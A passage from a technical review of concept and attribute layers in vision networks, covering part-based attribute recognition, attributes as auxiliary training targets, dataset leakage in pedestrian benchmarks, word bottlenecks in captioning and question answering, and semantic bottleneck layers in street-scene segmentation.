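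The eight-layer network without parts matched PANDA's 79.0%. Gkioxari and colleagues conclude that PANDA's large gain came mainly from comparing it with a weak whole-person baseline, and suggest that explicit parts may stop helping as networks improve. In their results, parts added 6.9 points with eight layers and 1.1 with sixteen. Higher scores leave less room for gains, but that explains only some of the drop, since parts closed a third of the gap to 100% with eight layers and about a tenth with sixteen.

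Some of the gain may not require detecting body parts. Cutting the person's box into top, middle and bottom thirds raised the eight-layer network's score from 79.1% to 81.1%, and its score for glasses from 43.3% to 51.2%. A closer view of the upper third evidently helps even without locating the head. Real part detectors with the same fine-tuning reached 83.1% overall and 60.5% for glasses.

### Was there too little data to learn pose?

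Gkioxari and colleagues' results count against the strong form of PANDA's conjecture. Fine-tuning an ImageNet network matched PANDA's accuracy without poselets and, apparently, without the extra Facebook photographs. Doubling the network's depth then raised the glasses score, still without parts, from 43.3% to 72.5%, above PANDA's 69.95%. ImageNet and a few thousand labelled people were enough, provided the network was sufficiently deep and fine-tuned.

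A shortage of training photographs did limit a network trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues trained gender classifiers on 23,500, 45,000 and 90,000 photographs, and the whole-person network improved almost in proportion to the number of photographs. PANDA's part networks gained less from additional data, perhaps because each photograph already supplied about 60 patches, but they stayed ahead even at 90,000. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the whole-person network would catch up with more photographs.

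Birds are a harder case, with only about 30 training images per species. In *Fine-grained pose prediction, normalization, and recognition*, Zhang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2015) reported the best results on CUB at the time with a network that learned from key points as well as species labels, and they thought such supervision was still useful. Zhang, who was also PANDA's first author, was therefore still using part labels after Gkioxari and colleagues' paper. Part labels probably remained useful for longer where classes had few images and differed in small details.

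These results don't establish that deep networks represent pose separately from appearance, because a network could score well just by learning many views of a hat. Gkioxari and colleagues report averages over all viewpoints. A comparison of frontal and profile views, like the one for PANDA, would have been more informative.

### Pedestrians and learned attention

Surveillance images make small attributes even harder to see. The smallest image in PETA, a standard pedestrian dataset, measures 17×39 pixels. *Pose Guided Deep Model for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition in Surveillance Scenarios* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used pedestrian datasets without key-point labels, so it took the labels from an existing pose estimator. Its network learns to reproduce 14 named points, including the head, left elbow and right knee, with less weight on points where the estimator's confidence was low.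 It then selects a region around each point, computes 256 features from each region, and predicts the attributes from all 14 regions. The final score combines this prediction with one from a network applied to the whole person.

*Deep View-Sensitive Pedestrian Attribute Inference in an end-to-end Model* (2017) used a coarser named quantity, the camera's direction relative to the person, to adapt its attribute predictions.

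*HydraPlus-Net* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) is trained using only attribute labels, without part labels. It uses attention maps, which are grids of weights that multiply the network's features so that some places in the image count more than others. The network computes eight maps at each of three depths and applies them to the features at all three. A map from a late layer can therefore emphasize an earlier layer's finer features in the area around a phone, for example. During training, the maps adapt to whatever helps predict the attributes.

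The next table gives mean accuracy (in per cent), the average of the success rates on people with and without each attribute. RAP images come from indoor cameras and PA-100K images from outdoor ones.

| System | PETA | RAP | PA-100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, whole person | 82.78 | 73.77 | 73.92 |
| Li and colleagues, pose regions | 82.27 | 74.24 | 75.01 |
| Li and colleagues, combined | 82.97 | 74.31 | 74.95 |
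| HydraPlus-Net without attention | 80.58 | 74.44 | 72.30 |
| HydraPlus-Net | 81.77 | 76.12 | 74.21 |

Neither HydraPlus-Net nor the pose-guided system is clearly more accurate. HydraPlus-Net did better on RAP, where about a third of the images show partly hidden people. Li and colleagues suspect that wrong key points hurt their pose-guided system there. Their system did better on the other two datasets, using an older and shallower network. All the gains are small, and both full systems contain more than one network, which often helps by itself.

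Attention had the practical advantage of needing no key points or pose estimator, but it also removed the last named quantity between image and answer. Liu and colleagues observed that one map highlighted the head and shoulders of different pedestrians and another highlighted the background, but they assigned these descriptions after training. A misplaced head point in the pose-guided system counts as an error, but no standard used in training makes it an error for the "head" map to highlight a handbag.

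## Attributes as extra training targets for faces and pedestrians

Sometimes a pedestrian's attributes are what a user wants, as when police search camera footage for someone with a red backpack. Attributes can also serve as auxiliary supervision, which means they help train a network for another task, such as finding pedestrians or recognising the same person on a different camera.

### One network with several outputs

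Each target has its own small final layer, or head, which turns the shared features h into an output. During training, every head's error passes back into the shared layers, where the errors add up:

∂L/∂h = ∂L_task/∂h + Σₜ λₜ ∂Lₜ/∂h

Lₜ is the error on attribute t, and λₜ is its weight. Suppose a network's main task is to find the corners of a mouth, and it also has to predict "smiling". In an invented example, reducing the error on the corners for one photograph would raise a certain feature by 0.4, and reducing the error on "smiling" would raise it by 0.3. With λ = 1, the feature rises by 0.7. If reducing the attribute's error would lower the feature by 0.5 instead, the feature falls by 0.1, which is the wrong direction for the main task. With λ = 0.1, it would still rise by 0.35. The choice of attributes and their weights therefore both matter.

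In *Learning Deep Representation for Face Alignment with Auxiliary Attributes*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2014) tested this on facial landmarks. Their network, TCDCN, takes a 60×60-pixel grey image and outputs the positions of five points: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Extra heads predict 22 attributes, including "smiling", "eyeglasses" and the direction of the head. The training set had 19,000 celebrity faces labelled with both landmarks and attributes. To show why attributes might help, they averaged many photographs. The average of all faces is blurred around the mouth, while the average of smiling faces seen from the front has visible mouth corners. Features that separate these groups should make the corners easier to find.

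A face counted as a failure if the average error exceeded 10% of the distance between the eyes. Training with all 22 attributes lowered the failure rate by over 7% (presumably percentage points) compared with training on landmarks alone. Head direction and whole-face attributes such as gender helped most, and mouth attributes helped mainly at the corners of the mouth. An extra target with random labels made hardly any difference. This control is useful because an extra target might help just by making it harder for the network to memorise the photographs.

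Even a related attribute can become harmful later in training. "Eyeglasses" is easy to learn, and once its head starts to memorise individual photographs, its errors distort the shared features. TCDCN therefore keeps adjusting each λ. The adjustment starts from

μₜ = ρ × (relative fall in validation error) × (relative fall in training error)

where ρ is a constant, and validation error comes from photographs that the network doesn't learn from. Suppose that over the last few thousand steps the validation error fell from 0.50 to 0.45 and the training error from 0.40 to 0.30. The product of the two falls is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. If the validation error stops falling while the training error continues to fall, the product is zero. TCDCN then subtracts the attribute's current loss from μ and keeps the result between a small positive number and 1. An earlier version had switched an attribute off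 permanently once it stopped helping. Letting weights recover reduced the average landmark error from 8.21% to 7.95% of the distance between the eyes.

Training a network to predict landmarks can also help it predict attributes. *Deep Multi-task Multi-label CNN for Effective Facial Attribute Classification* (2020) makes attributes the main task and uses 72 landmarks as the extra target.

### Finding pedestrians

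A pedestrian detector easily confuses people with tree trunks and poles. Tian, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Pedestrian Detection aided by Deep Learning Semantic Tasks*, suspected that a single yes-or-no label gives a network too little information to tell them apart. In their TA-CNN system, a detector that needs less computation first proposes windows in a street image. A convolutional network then decides whether each window contains a pedestrian, and during training it also predicts nine attributes of the person.

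The next table gives the miss rate on Caltech, a set of street images. The miss rate is the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over settings ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

| Training targets | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 31.45 |
| Pedestrian and bag | 30.77 |
| Pedestrian and hat | 28.89 |
| Pedestrian and viewpoint | 28.20 |
| Pedestrian and all nine attributes | 25.64 |

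Each attribute helped on its own, though a difference of under a point, as for "bag", could be chance.

Tian and colleagues also took background patches from other datasets, which let them separate the effect of labels from that of extra images. With 5,000 additional patches showing traffic lights, labelled simply "not a pedestrian", the miss rate was 30.85%. Labelling the same patches "traffic light" lowered it by almost two points, to 28.92%. For patches of sky, the specific label lowered it by only 0.3 points, probably because few detectors mistake sky for a person. The full system reached a miss rate of 20.86%, but part of that gain came from an additional input that describes how each patch resembles clusters of training images.

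The attribute outputs were not especially accurate. They were right a little over 75% of the time on average, and the viewpoint output was right for only about 70% of people facing left or right. Training on an attribute can evidently improve the shared features even if the network doesn't predict that attribute reliably.

Zhou, Wu and Lam (2019), in *SSA-CNN*, later reported a miss rate of 6.27% on Caltech, though this figure may not be directly comparable. Their network has an extra training target, which is to mark the pixels that belong to pedestrians, and it also passes the features from that task to the detector.

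### Recognising a person on another camera

In person re-identification, a system receives a photograph of a pedestrian and ranks photographs from other cameras by how likely they are to show the same person. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Person Re-identification by Attribute and Identity Learning*, labelled two standard datasets with attributes such as sleeve length, bags and clothing colours. They trained a ResNet-50, a network pretrained on ImageNet, with the loss

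L = λ L_identity + (1/M) Σ L_attribute

Here λ weights the main task, and M is the number of attributes. Tests on held-out people favoured λ = 8.

After training, the system ignores all the heads and compares two photographs by the distance between their 2,048 shared features. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Adding attributes to identity training raised it from 73.69% to 84.29% on Market-1501 and from 64.22% to 70.69% on DukeMTMC-reID. Among the systems discussed here, these are the largest gains measured against the same network trained without attributes. The gain on Market-1501 shrank when Lin and colleagues added 500,000 images of other people and backgrounds to the search.

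The size of the gain is surprising at first, because the attribute labels are assigned per person, not per photograph. If a person wears a backpack, every photograph of that person is labelled "backpack", even one taken from the front in which it can't be seen. But identity labels treat any two people as equally different, while attribute labels also show that two strangers both have backpacks and long hair. This presumably helps with people who weren't in the training set. Labelling this way also makes the name a less reliable description of what the output detects, because an output that has learned to respond to people whose backpacks are hidden must be relying on something other than the backpack.

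Re-identification also improved without consistent gains in attribute accuracy. Average attribute accuracy on Market-1501 rose from 84.64% with attributes alone to 85.33% with both targets, and it barely changed on the Duke set. Accuracy for "backpack" on Market-1501 fell from 84.63% to 82.79%. Accuracy for "boots" fell on the Duke set, although Lin and colleagues found that removing boots from the training targets made re-identification there worse.

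### Attributes as the final answer

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. The dataset has about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities, with labels for 40 attributes. Their system, LNets+ANet, predicts these attributes as its final output, so there is no version without attributes to compare it with, but they could measure the benefit of training on identity.

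In this system, two networks fine-tuned on attribute labels locate the head and shoulders and then the face, by finding the area where their filters respond most strongly. A third network, trained to recognise 8,000 people and then to predict attributes, computes features of that area. Separate linear classifiers predict the attributes from these features. Average accuracy on CelebA was 87%, compared with 83% without the identity training. Training on more attributes also made the face locations more accurate, even though the training data had no boxes marking the faces.

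A drawback of identity training is that the network learns to disregard hats, because someone is the same person with or without one. Before fine-tuning, the network's top layer predicted gender and race better than lower layers did, but it was relatively poor at predicting expressions, hats and sunglasses.

In *MOON*, Rudd, Günther and Boult (2016) dropped the identity training and taught one 16-layer network all 40 attributes directly. Its average error was 9.06%, compared with 12.70% for LNets+ANet. The improvement was especially large for hair colour, necklaces and other attributes that have little to do with identity, though the deeper network probably accounts for some of it. Forty separate networks of the same design, one per attribute, had an error of 9.78%, so sharing features helped slightly.

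### The weighted loss for rare attributes

These averages overstate how well the networks recognize rare attributes. On CelebA, always answering "not bald" is 97.76% accurate, so LNets+ANet's 98% accuracy for "bald" is no real improvement.

With one network per attribute, designers can simply show it more bald people. With a shared network this doesn't work, because each extra photograph also changes the balance of the other 39 attributes. The weighting has to happen inside the loss. DeepMAR, a 2015 network for pedestrian attributes, introduced a weighted loss to that field, according to Jia, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking of Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*. The version that Jia and colleagues use, with weights from another paper, is

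L = −Σⱼ ωⱼ [yⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ)]

where yⱼ is 1 if the person has attribute j and 0 otherwise, and pⱼ is the network's output. If r is the share of training images with the attribute, the weight ω is e^(1−r) for images that have it and e^r for images that don't.

MOON uses a squared error with targets of +1 and −1. To balance an attribute's two values, it includes every image with the rarer value in that attribute's error but leaves out most images with the more common value. An image left out for one attribute can still count for others.

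Suppose 5% of pedestrians wear hats, and 30% of blurry figures of a certain kind do. The table shows what an ideally trained network would output for such a figure, with MOON's output converted to a percentage.

| Loss | Weight with hat | Weight without hat | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 | 1 | 30% | No hat |
| Exponential weights | 2.59 | 1.05 | 51% | Hat |
| MOON, balanced | 1 | 0.053 | 89% | Hat |

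The exponential weights are a mild correction. However rare the attribute, an image with it counts at most 2.72 times as much as one without it, while MOON's balancing has no such limit.

Among ten of these blurry figures, the unweighted network misses three hats. The weighted ones find all three but also report seven hats that don't exist. The same tradeoff appeared on CelebA, where balancing raised MOON's ordinary error from 9.06% to 13.67% but lowered its balanced error, which averages the error rates on faces with and without the attribute, from 21.41% to 12.98%. Which network is better depends on whether a missed hat is worse than a false one. In either weighted version, an output of "51% hat" does not mean that about half of such people wear hats.

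Rudd and colleagues also used the 40 outputs as a bottleneck, training a second classifier to decide from them alone whether two photographs show the same person. Its accuracy was 85.05% with balanced attributes and 84.73% with unbalanced ones, a difference well within the uncertainty. Features learned from identity labels had already passed 99% on this benchmark.

### What a correct attribute leaves open

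In TCDCN, TA-CNN and the re-identification network, a correct attribute prediction is weak evidence about how the network reached its main answer, because the heads share features but can each use different ones. Suppose a detector has one feature for the outline of a hat and one for pavement. The "hat" head uses the outline, and the "pedestrian" head has learned to use the pavement, because most pedestrians in the training images walk on it. Both outputs are right for a man in a hat on the pavement, but when he steps onto grass, the network still detects the hat but not the pedestrian.

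The joint loss does not rule this out. Training on the attribute errors makes it likely that h contains information about hats, and the gains above show that such information often helps, but the main head need not use it. Correcting "hat" by hand would not reveal the problem, since the pedestrian score doesn't depend on that output. The same is true of the multi-task network that Koh and colleagues later trained on birds for comparison with their bottleneck.

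The attributes are the final output of LNets+ANet and MOON, so a person who corrects an attribute corrects the result. The correction affects a further decision only if someone builds another system that uses the attributes as input, as Rudd and colleagues did for face pairs.

### The same people in training and test images

Both uses of attributes require concept accuracy to be measured fairly, but the standard measure for pedestrians was flawed. PETA and RAP, two of the main benchmarks, split their photographs randomly into training and test sets. Surveillance cameras take many pictures of the same person within seconds, so nearly identical pictures ended up in both sets.

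Jia and colleagues found that 1,106 people in PETA appeared in both the training and test sets, and that 57.7% of the test images showed one of them. In RAPv2, an enlarged version of RAP, the share was at least 31.5%. They could not measure the overlap in the original RAP, which has no identity labels, but they saw many near-duplicates there too. One recent method, MsVAA, had a mean accuracy 20.5 points lower on people in PETA who were not in the training set than on people who were. A network can get the attributes of someone in the training set right by matching their clothes to a training image and reusing its labels.

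They then split both datasets again so that no person appears in both the training and test sets. The results are mean accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 50.

| Method | PETA, old split | PETA, new split | RAPv2, old split | RAPv2, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAC | 83.63 | 71.05 | 76.74 | 70.20 |
| MsVAA | – | 71.03 | – | 71.32 |
| Plain ResNet-50 | – | 71.84 | – | 70.83 |

VAC, another method of the time, lost 12.6 points on PETA. The new PETA split has more training images than the old one, so a shortage of data can't explain the drop. A shortage might explain some of the drop on RAPv2, where the new split has only 14,729 training images instead of 50,957.

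VAC and MsVAA add components that locate where an attribute appears in the image. On the new splits, neither was clearly better than a plain network with the weighted loss. Jia and colleagues argue that earlier papers had compared such methods with poorly trained baselines, much as Gkioxari and colleagues had argued about PANDA. The PETA and RAP scores for HydraPlus-Net and the pose-guided system come from the old random splits, so they are probably too high as well.

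The overlap does not affect results on PA-100K, CelebA or the two re-identification datasets, because none of them has the same person in both the training and test sets.

Four years later, *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition as Label-balanced Multi-label Learning* (2024) used the corrected versions of PETA and RAP as its realistic test, and its method still improved on earlier ones there. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2024) makes a different criticism of the established datasets, that their scenes are simple and vary little in background or in how people dress. It offers a new benchmark and a recognition system that adds a large language model.

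## Predicted words as the input to captioning and question answering

An image captioner generates a sentence about a photograph, such as "a dog catches a frisbee in a park". A visual question-answering system takes a photograph and a question and returns a short answer. For either task, a designer can take the names for a named layer from the captions people wrote for the training images, so the designer needs no attribute table.

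### The standard captioner of 2015

The usual captioner had two parts. A convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, turned the image into a list of features v, and a recurrent network turned these features into a sentence. A recurrent network writes one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the state h, which summarises the sentence so far. In its simplest form, the state at step t is

h_t = σ(W x_{t−1} + U h_{t−1} + z_t)

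Here x_{t−1} is the previous word, W and U are learned weight matrices, and σ maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1. The image enters through z_t, which depends on v at the first step and is zero afterwards. A final layer turns h_t into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The system picks a likely word and repeats until it produces an end marker. Most captioners used an LSTM, a recurrent network with extra memory for long sentences. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) added attention over places in the image, recomputed for each word of the caption.

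Older captioners detected objects and attributes first, then fitted them into sentence templates. Newer captioners skipped the detection stage and scored higher. In *What Value Do Explicit High Level Concepts Have in Vision to Language Problems?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2015) asked whether avoiding explicit concepts had helped or hurt the newer captioners.

Most of the experiments used COCO, a collection of 123,287 everyday photographs with at least five human captions each. Two automatic scores compare a new caption with the human ones. BLEU-4 measures how many of the new caption's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the human captions. CIDEr is similar but gives more weight to rare phrases, and it can exceed 1. Both are rough guides to quality. In *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014) reported a BLEU score of 0.257 for their system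 and 0.193 for captions written by people, but human judges rated the system's caption as equal to or better than the human one in only 34% of comparisons.

### From 256 words to a sentence

Wu and colleagues kept the recurrent network and changed its input.

1. They take the 256 most common words from the training captions, after merging forms such as "ride" and "riding". The list contains nouns, verbs and adjectives. An image counts as an example of every listed word that appears in its captions.
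2. They fine-tune a pretrained network, VGG, to predict these words, with a separate yes-or-no error for each.
3. For a new image, another algorithm proposes hundreds of windows that may contain objects. The system sorts them into ten groups by how much they overlap, keeps the best five from each group and adds the whole image, which makes 51 windows.
4. The network computes all 256 probabilities for each window, and the system keeps the highest value for each word. If "frisbee" gets 0.2 from the whole image and 0.9 from one small window, the result is 0.9.
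5. The 256 probabilities replace v at the first step of the LSTM.

This input is a bottleneck because the LSTM can write 8,791 different words but receives only 256 numbers from the image. If "leash" is not on the list of words to predict, the system can still write it, but only because captions that mention a dog and a walk often mention a leash too.

The next table gives their results on COCO.

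| Input to the LSTM | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| VGG features, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| VGG features, fine-tuned on the 256 words | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Word scores from simple classifiers on the fine-tuned features | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Word probabilities from 51 windows | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| True words | 0.40 | 1.07 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that an explicit representation of image content improves results, which would mean that direct captioners succeeded despite lacking one. The table supports this, but replacing features with named scores accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.38 rise in CIDEr between the first row and the fourth. Fine-tuning on the words while the LSTM still received unnamed features added 0.17, which is a benefit of the labels and not of the bottleneck. Moving from the simple classifiers to the full word predictor added another 0.12, probably because small windows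 give a closer view of small objects.

Limiting the LSTM's input to word probabilities did not reduce captioning accuracy. When Wu and colleagues added the image features, BLEU-1, the score for single words, fell from 0.74 to 0.71. They suspect that the word layer helps by discarding irrelevant detail that the language network might otherwise treat as meaningful.

The last row overestimates what perfect word prediction would achieve. The "true" words come from the human captions of the test image, and the scores compare the output with those same captions. The system therefore receives part of the answer, including which of the many visible things people chose to mention.

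### Questions and outside knowledge

For question answering, one LSTM encodes the question and passes its final state to a second LSTM, which also receives the 256 probabilities and generates the answer. Wu and colleagues used two datasets built on COCO images. COCO-QA has one-word answers about objects, numbers, colours and places. VQA has 614,163 open-ended questions with ten human answers each, and an answer gets full credit if at least three people gave it.

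| Input | COCO-QA accuracy (%) | VQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | – | 48.89 |
| Question and fine-tuned VGG features | 58.34 | 55.34 |
| Question and predicted words | 61.38 | 55.84 |
| Question, predicted words and WordNet | – | 57.62 |
| Question and true words | 67.66 | – |

On VQA, predicted words scored only half a point higher than fine-tuned features. Much of the accuracy comes from knowing which answers are common, since a system that received no image was less than seven points behind. The gain on COCO-QA may be larger because its creators generated the questions automatically from captions, so the words that matter in captions tend to matter in the questions too.

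Named outputs have the advantage that one can look them up. Wu and colleagues used WordNet, a database that links related English words, to expand the 256 words to 9,762. Each new word had to have a direct link to a word on the list and occur in at least five training questions. Its value is

v_j = max_i (p_i × S_ij)

where p_i is the probability of listed word i, and S_ij measures how similar the two words are in ordinary text. Suppose "bed" has a probability of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 to "sleep", and "couch" has 0.3 and 0.5. The value for "sleep" is the larger of 0.54 and 0.15.

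The expansion raised VQA accuracy by almost two points. On "why" questions, accuracy rose from 7.77% to 9.88%, which is still very low. The 9,762 values are all computed from the original 256, so they contain no new information about the image. The expansion also makes the names less exact, since a value of 0.54 for "sleep" means that the photograph probably shows something connected with sleep, not that anyone in it is probably asleep.

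A longer version, *Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering Based on Attributes and External Knowledge* (2016), also uses automatically generated captions and text from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The system looks up the most probable words, keeps the passages that are relevant to the question and turns them into a vector for the LSTM. In one example, the question is why people sitting on a sunny beach have umbrellas, and a passage about umbrellas mentions the answer, shade. This version reached 59.50% on VQA and 70.98% on COCO-QA.

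### Captioners that also use image features

Fang and colleagues' system came before Wu and colleagues' and won the 2015 COCO captioning challenge. It has detectors for the 1,000 most common caption words. The captions don't show where in the image a word applies, so Fang and colleagues train with multiple instance learning, which needs only a label for the whole image. They combine the probabilities p_j from all windows as

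p = 1 − ∏_j (1 − p_j)

This is the probability that at least one window shows the word, if the windows are independent, so many weak responses can add up. If each of 144 windows has a probability of 0.02, the probability for the image is 0.95. Taking the maximum, as Wu and colleagues do, would give 0.02.

The detectors' average precision was 41.4% for nouns, 24.9% for adjectives and 20.7% for verbs. It was 66.4% for "red" but 2.5% for "few". So a listed word can be nearly useless as a concept even when it is common in captions.

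The language model in this system receives the detected words and no image features. It removes each word from the list after using it, which discourages repetition. But the system then chooses among many candidate sentences by comparing a vector for the image with a vector for each sentence. Image features can therefore affect which sentence is chosen, though they can't add words to it. Adding this comparison raised BLEU from 0.236 to 0.257. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the system's success relied on this final selection step, and that Fang and colleagues had not discussed how much the detected words helped.

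*Image Captioning with Semantic Attention* (You, Jin and colleagues, 2016) feeds image features to the language model only at the first step. After that, the model uses the ten words predicted as most probable for the image. Before generating each word of the caption, it weights the ten by their relevance to the previous word and to its own current state. After "riding a", for example, "motorcycle" gets a large weight.

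These weights helped mainly when the words were correct. On COCO, BLEU-4 with detected words was 0.304 with attention and 0.301 with a simple merger of the top few words. With true words, the scores were 0.534 and 0.379. The true words again came from the reference captions, which inflates both scores in the second comparison, but the contrast suggests that errors in the word list removed most of the benefit of attention. In one example from You et al., the detected word "clock" shifted the caption's focus from the main objects to a clock tower in the background.

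Gan, Gan and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Compositional Networks for Visual Captioning*, gave the words more influence. Image features again enter only at the first step, but the probabilities s of 1,000 words change the weights of the recurrent network itself:

W(s) = s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + … + s_K W_K

Each word k has its own grid of weights W_k. If "dog" has a probability of 1 and "grass" 0.5, the network for that image uses the "dog" grid plus the "grass" grid multiplied by 0.5. U changes in the same way. A thousand full grids would need too many weights, so the grids share most of their components.

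Gan and colleagues also compared simpler inputs on COCO, all using features from the same pretrained ResNet-152. CIDEr was 0.889 with image features alone, 0.952 with words alone and 0.970 with both. The full model reached 1.012. Words alone did better than features alone, as Wu and colleagues had found, but by only 0.06. Adding the features to the words helped a little, while it had hurt in Wu and colleagues' test. Whether such a side channel helps seems to depend on the features and on how the designer feeds them in.

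Gan and colleagues also edited the predicted words to see how the captions changed. For a photograph of a dog on grass, replacing the word "grass" with "bed" changed the caption to "a white dog laying on top of a bed". Replacing "road" and "street" with "ocean" for a photograph of a bus produced a caption about a bus driving in the ocean. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often such edits work. Other examples show the effect of the side channel. For a photograph of soft toys, the most probable animal word was "dog", and a version of the model without image features described a dog on a stuffed animal. The full model wrote "teddy bear", which is a better caption but also shows that the full model can ignore a word on its list.

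### Answering from words and a caption

Li, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Tell-and-Answer*, returned to a strict bottleneck for question answering, and their aim was to explain the answers. Their system predicts 256 words from the whole image and generates a caption with a standard captioner. One LSTM encodes the caption, another encodes the question, and a final layer chooses among 3,000 answers using both results and the word probabilities. The answering part receives no image features. (Bucher and colleagues took a related route for image retrieval when they replaced an image with a caption and a dialogue about it.)

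On VQA, accuracy was 56.76% with the predicted words alone, 57.91% with the caption alone and 59.93% with both. HieCoAtt, which used attention over image features, reached 61.80%, about two points above the result with both readable inputs. An ensemble with extra training data reached 66.70%.

A person can edit the caption and see how the answer changes. For a photograph of people playing frisbee, the model named the sport correctly when given the generated caption. When Li and colleagues changed "frisbee" to "soccer" in the caption, the model answered "soccer". When they gave it an empty caption, it answered "tennis", the most common answer to that question in training.

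Using human captions instead of generated ones improved accuracy by only 1.2 points. In a test with the caption as the only input besides the question, accuracy was 46.21% with an empty caption, 54.85% with a generated one and 56.05% with the most relevant human caption. The gain was probably small because a caption describes what is prominent, while a question may be about a detail such as the drink in a glass at the edge of the picture.

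The predicted words also let Li and colleagues estimate how many correct answers were guesses. They counted an answer as guessed if the predicted words and the caption shared little vocabulary with the question. Nearly 30% of the correct answers met this criterion, and over 65% of those were answers to yes-or-no questions. The measure is crude, since a caption about snow could help to answer "is it winter?" without sharing any important word with it. But guessing is a real problem, and an end-to-end network provides no comparable list of words to check for it.

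About 80% of wrong answers came with irrelevant descriptions, which points to the description stage as the main source of error. In a smaller group, the needed information was present but the answering stage failed to use it. For one photograph, the caption described a cow walking in the street and the word list included "bus", but the system answered "car" when asked what was walking next to the bus. Module networks, which assemble a program for each question, address this kind of reasoning more directly.

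### Names as labels for region features

In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), Anderson, He and colleagues used names during training but left them out of the input to the language part. They call selecting regions from the image alone "bottom-up" attention, and weighting those regions by the question or the partial caption "top-down" attention.

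The bottom-up stage is an object detector trained on Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 images with detailed labels. It learns 1,600 object names and 400 attribute names. During training, an extra output layer predicts an attribute for each region from the region's features and the true object name. This trains the features to represent colour and material as well as the kind of object. After training, the detector selects up to 100 regions per image, each with a vector v_i of 2,048 unnamed numbers.

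The captioner or question-answering network receives only these vectors. At each step it computes a weight α_i for every region and uses the weighted average

v̂ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_k v_k

With bottom-up attention, the detector can still label a region "red bus", but correcting "red" to "blue" would not affect the caption, whereas in Gan and colleagues' model the same correction changed the caption to describe a blue bus. Attribute names were again auxiliary supervision, as in the pedestrian detectors.

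Replacing a regular grid of ResNet features with the region features raised the captioner's CIDEr score on COCO from 1.054 to 1.135. Accuracy on VQA v2, a version of the dataset that makes guessing harder, rose from 59.4% to 63.2%. An ensemble of these models won the 2017 VQA challenge. Anderson and colleagues did not train a detector without the attribute labels, so the gains could come from the regions, the object names, the additional images or the attributes.

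Explicit word vectors then fell out of use, probably for several reasons. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the change, because Anderson and colleagues' ensemble scored only slightly higher on the COCO test server (CIDEr 1.179) than a captioner that used attributes (1.16). But a word list has one value for "red" and one for "bus", so a red bus next to a white car can produce the same list as a white bus next to a red car. A region vector keeps the colour together with the object and isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary. Anderson and colleagues also released their features, which other researchers could use in place of the old ones without redesigning their systems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) lists eight other question-answering models with attention over objects.

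Vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 with public designs generally pass unnamed image vectors directly to a large language model. Some pipelines still turn an image or video into text first and have a language model answer from that text, but they use free-form descriptions rather than words from a fixed list.

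## Semantic bottleneck layers for street-scene segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image. Unlike a list of predicted words, a named layer inside such a network can record which pixels show each concept, with one map for "wheel", another for "brick" and so on. In *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) added a named layer to a street-scene segmentation network that already worked well. They measured how much accuracy it lost when the later layers had to rely on named parts and materials.

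The test images come from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with 19 classes, such as road, building, person and car. The network is PSPNet, which passes an image through the blocks of a ResNet-101 and then a pyramid module. This module averages the features over regions of different sizes, up to the whole image, and gives these averages to every location so the last layers can use context.

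### Inserting the layer

The concept labels come from Broden+, a collection of datasets in which people marked pixels with 377 kinds of parts and materials. Losch and colleagues picked 70 that seemed relevant to streets: 11 materials, including brick, glass and skin, and 59 parts, including 14 of a person, nine of a car and five of a building. They left out whole objects such as "car" because using the segmentation classes as concepts would mostly shift the segmentation to an earlier layer.

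1. They take a PSPNet that someone has already trained on Cityscapes, and freeze it.
2. They choose a position in the network. At each location p, the network has a list of features h(p) there. On the Broden+ images, they train a linear detector for each concept c:

   s_c(p) = w_c · h(p) + b_c

Parts and materials have separate training errors, because one pixel can show both a wheel and rubber. The 70 scores then replace the features, and the next layer is changed to accept 70 channels. Everything after the scores is retrained on Cityscapes, while the earlier layers and the detectors stay frozen.

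This is a bottleneck because the later layers receive only the scores. Since the detectors are frozen, training on street scenes can't change what the "door" detector responds to. However, the detectors are trained to detect named concepts in one collection of photographs and must then work on another.

Cars, vans, trucks and buses each have their own "wheel" channel, and a detector can't distinguish a van's wheel from a car's without partly recognising the vehicle. The concept detectors therefore do part of the segmentation themselves.

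### The cost at each position

The table gives results on the 500 validation images, in per cent.

| Position of the named layer | Channels replaced by 70 concepts | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original PSPNet | – | 78.5 | 95.2 |
| None, trained longer | – | 76.2 | 95.6 |
| After block 1 | 128 | 74.4 | 95.5 |
| After block 2 | 256 | 74.7 | 95.5 |
| After block 3 | 512 | 73.1 | 95.1 |
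| After block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2 | 95.5 |
| After the pyramid | 4,096 | 72.8 | 94.7 |
| Penultimate layer | 512 | 65.1 | 94.3 |

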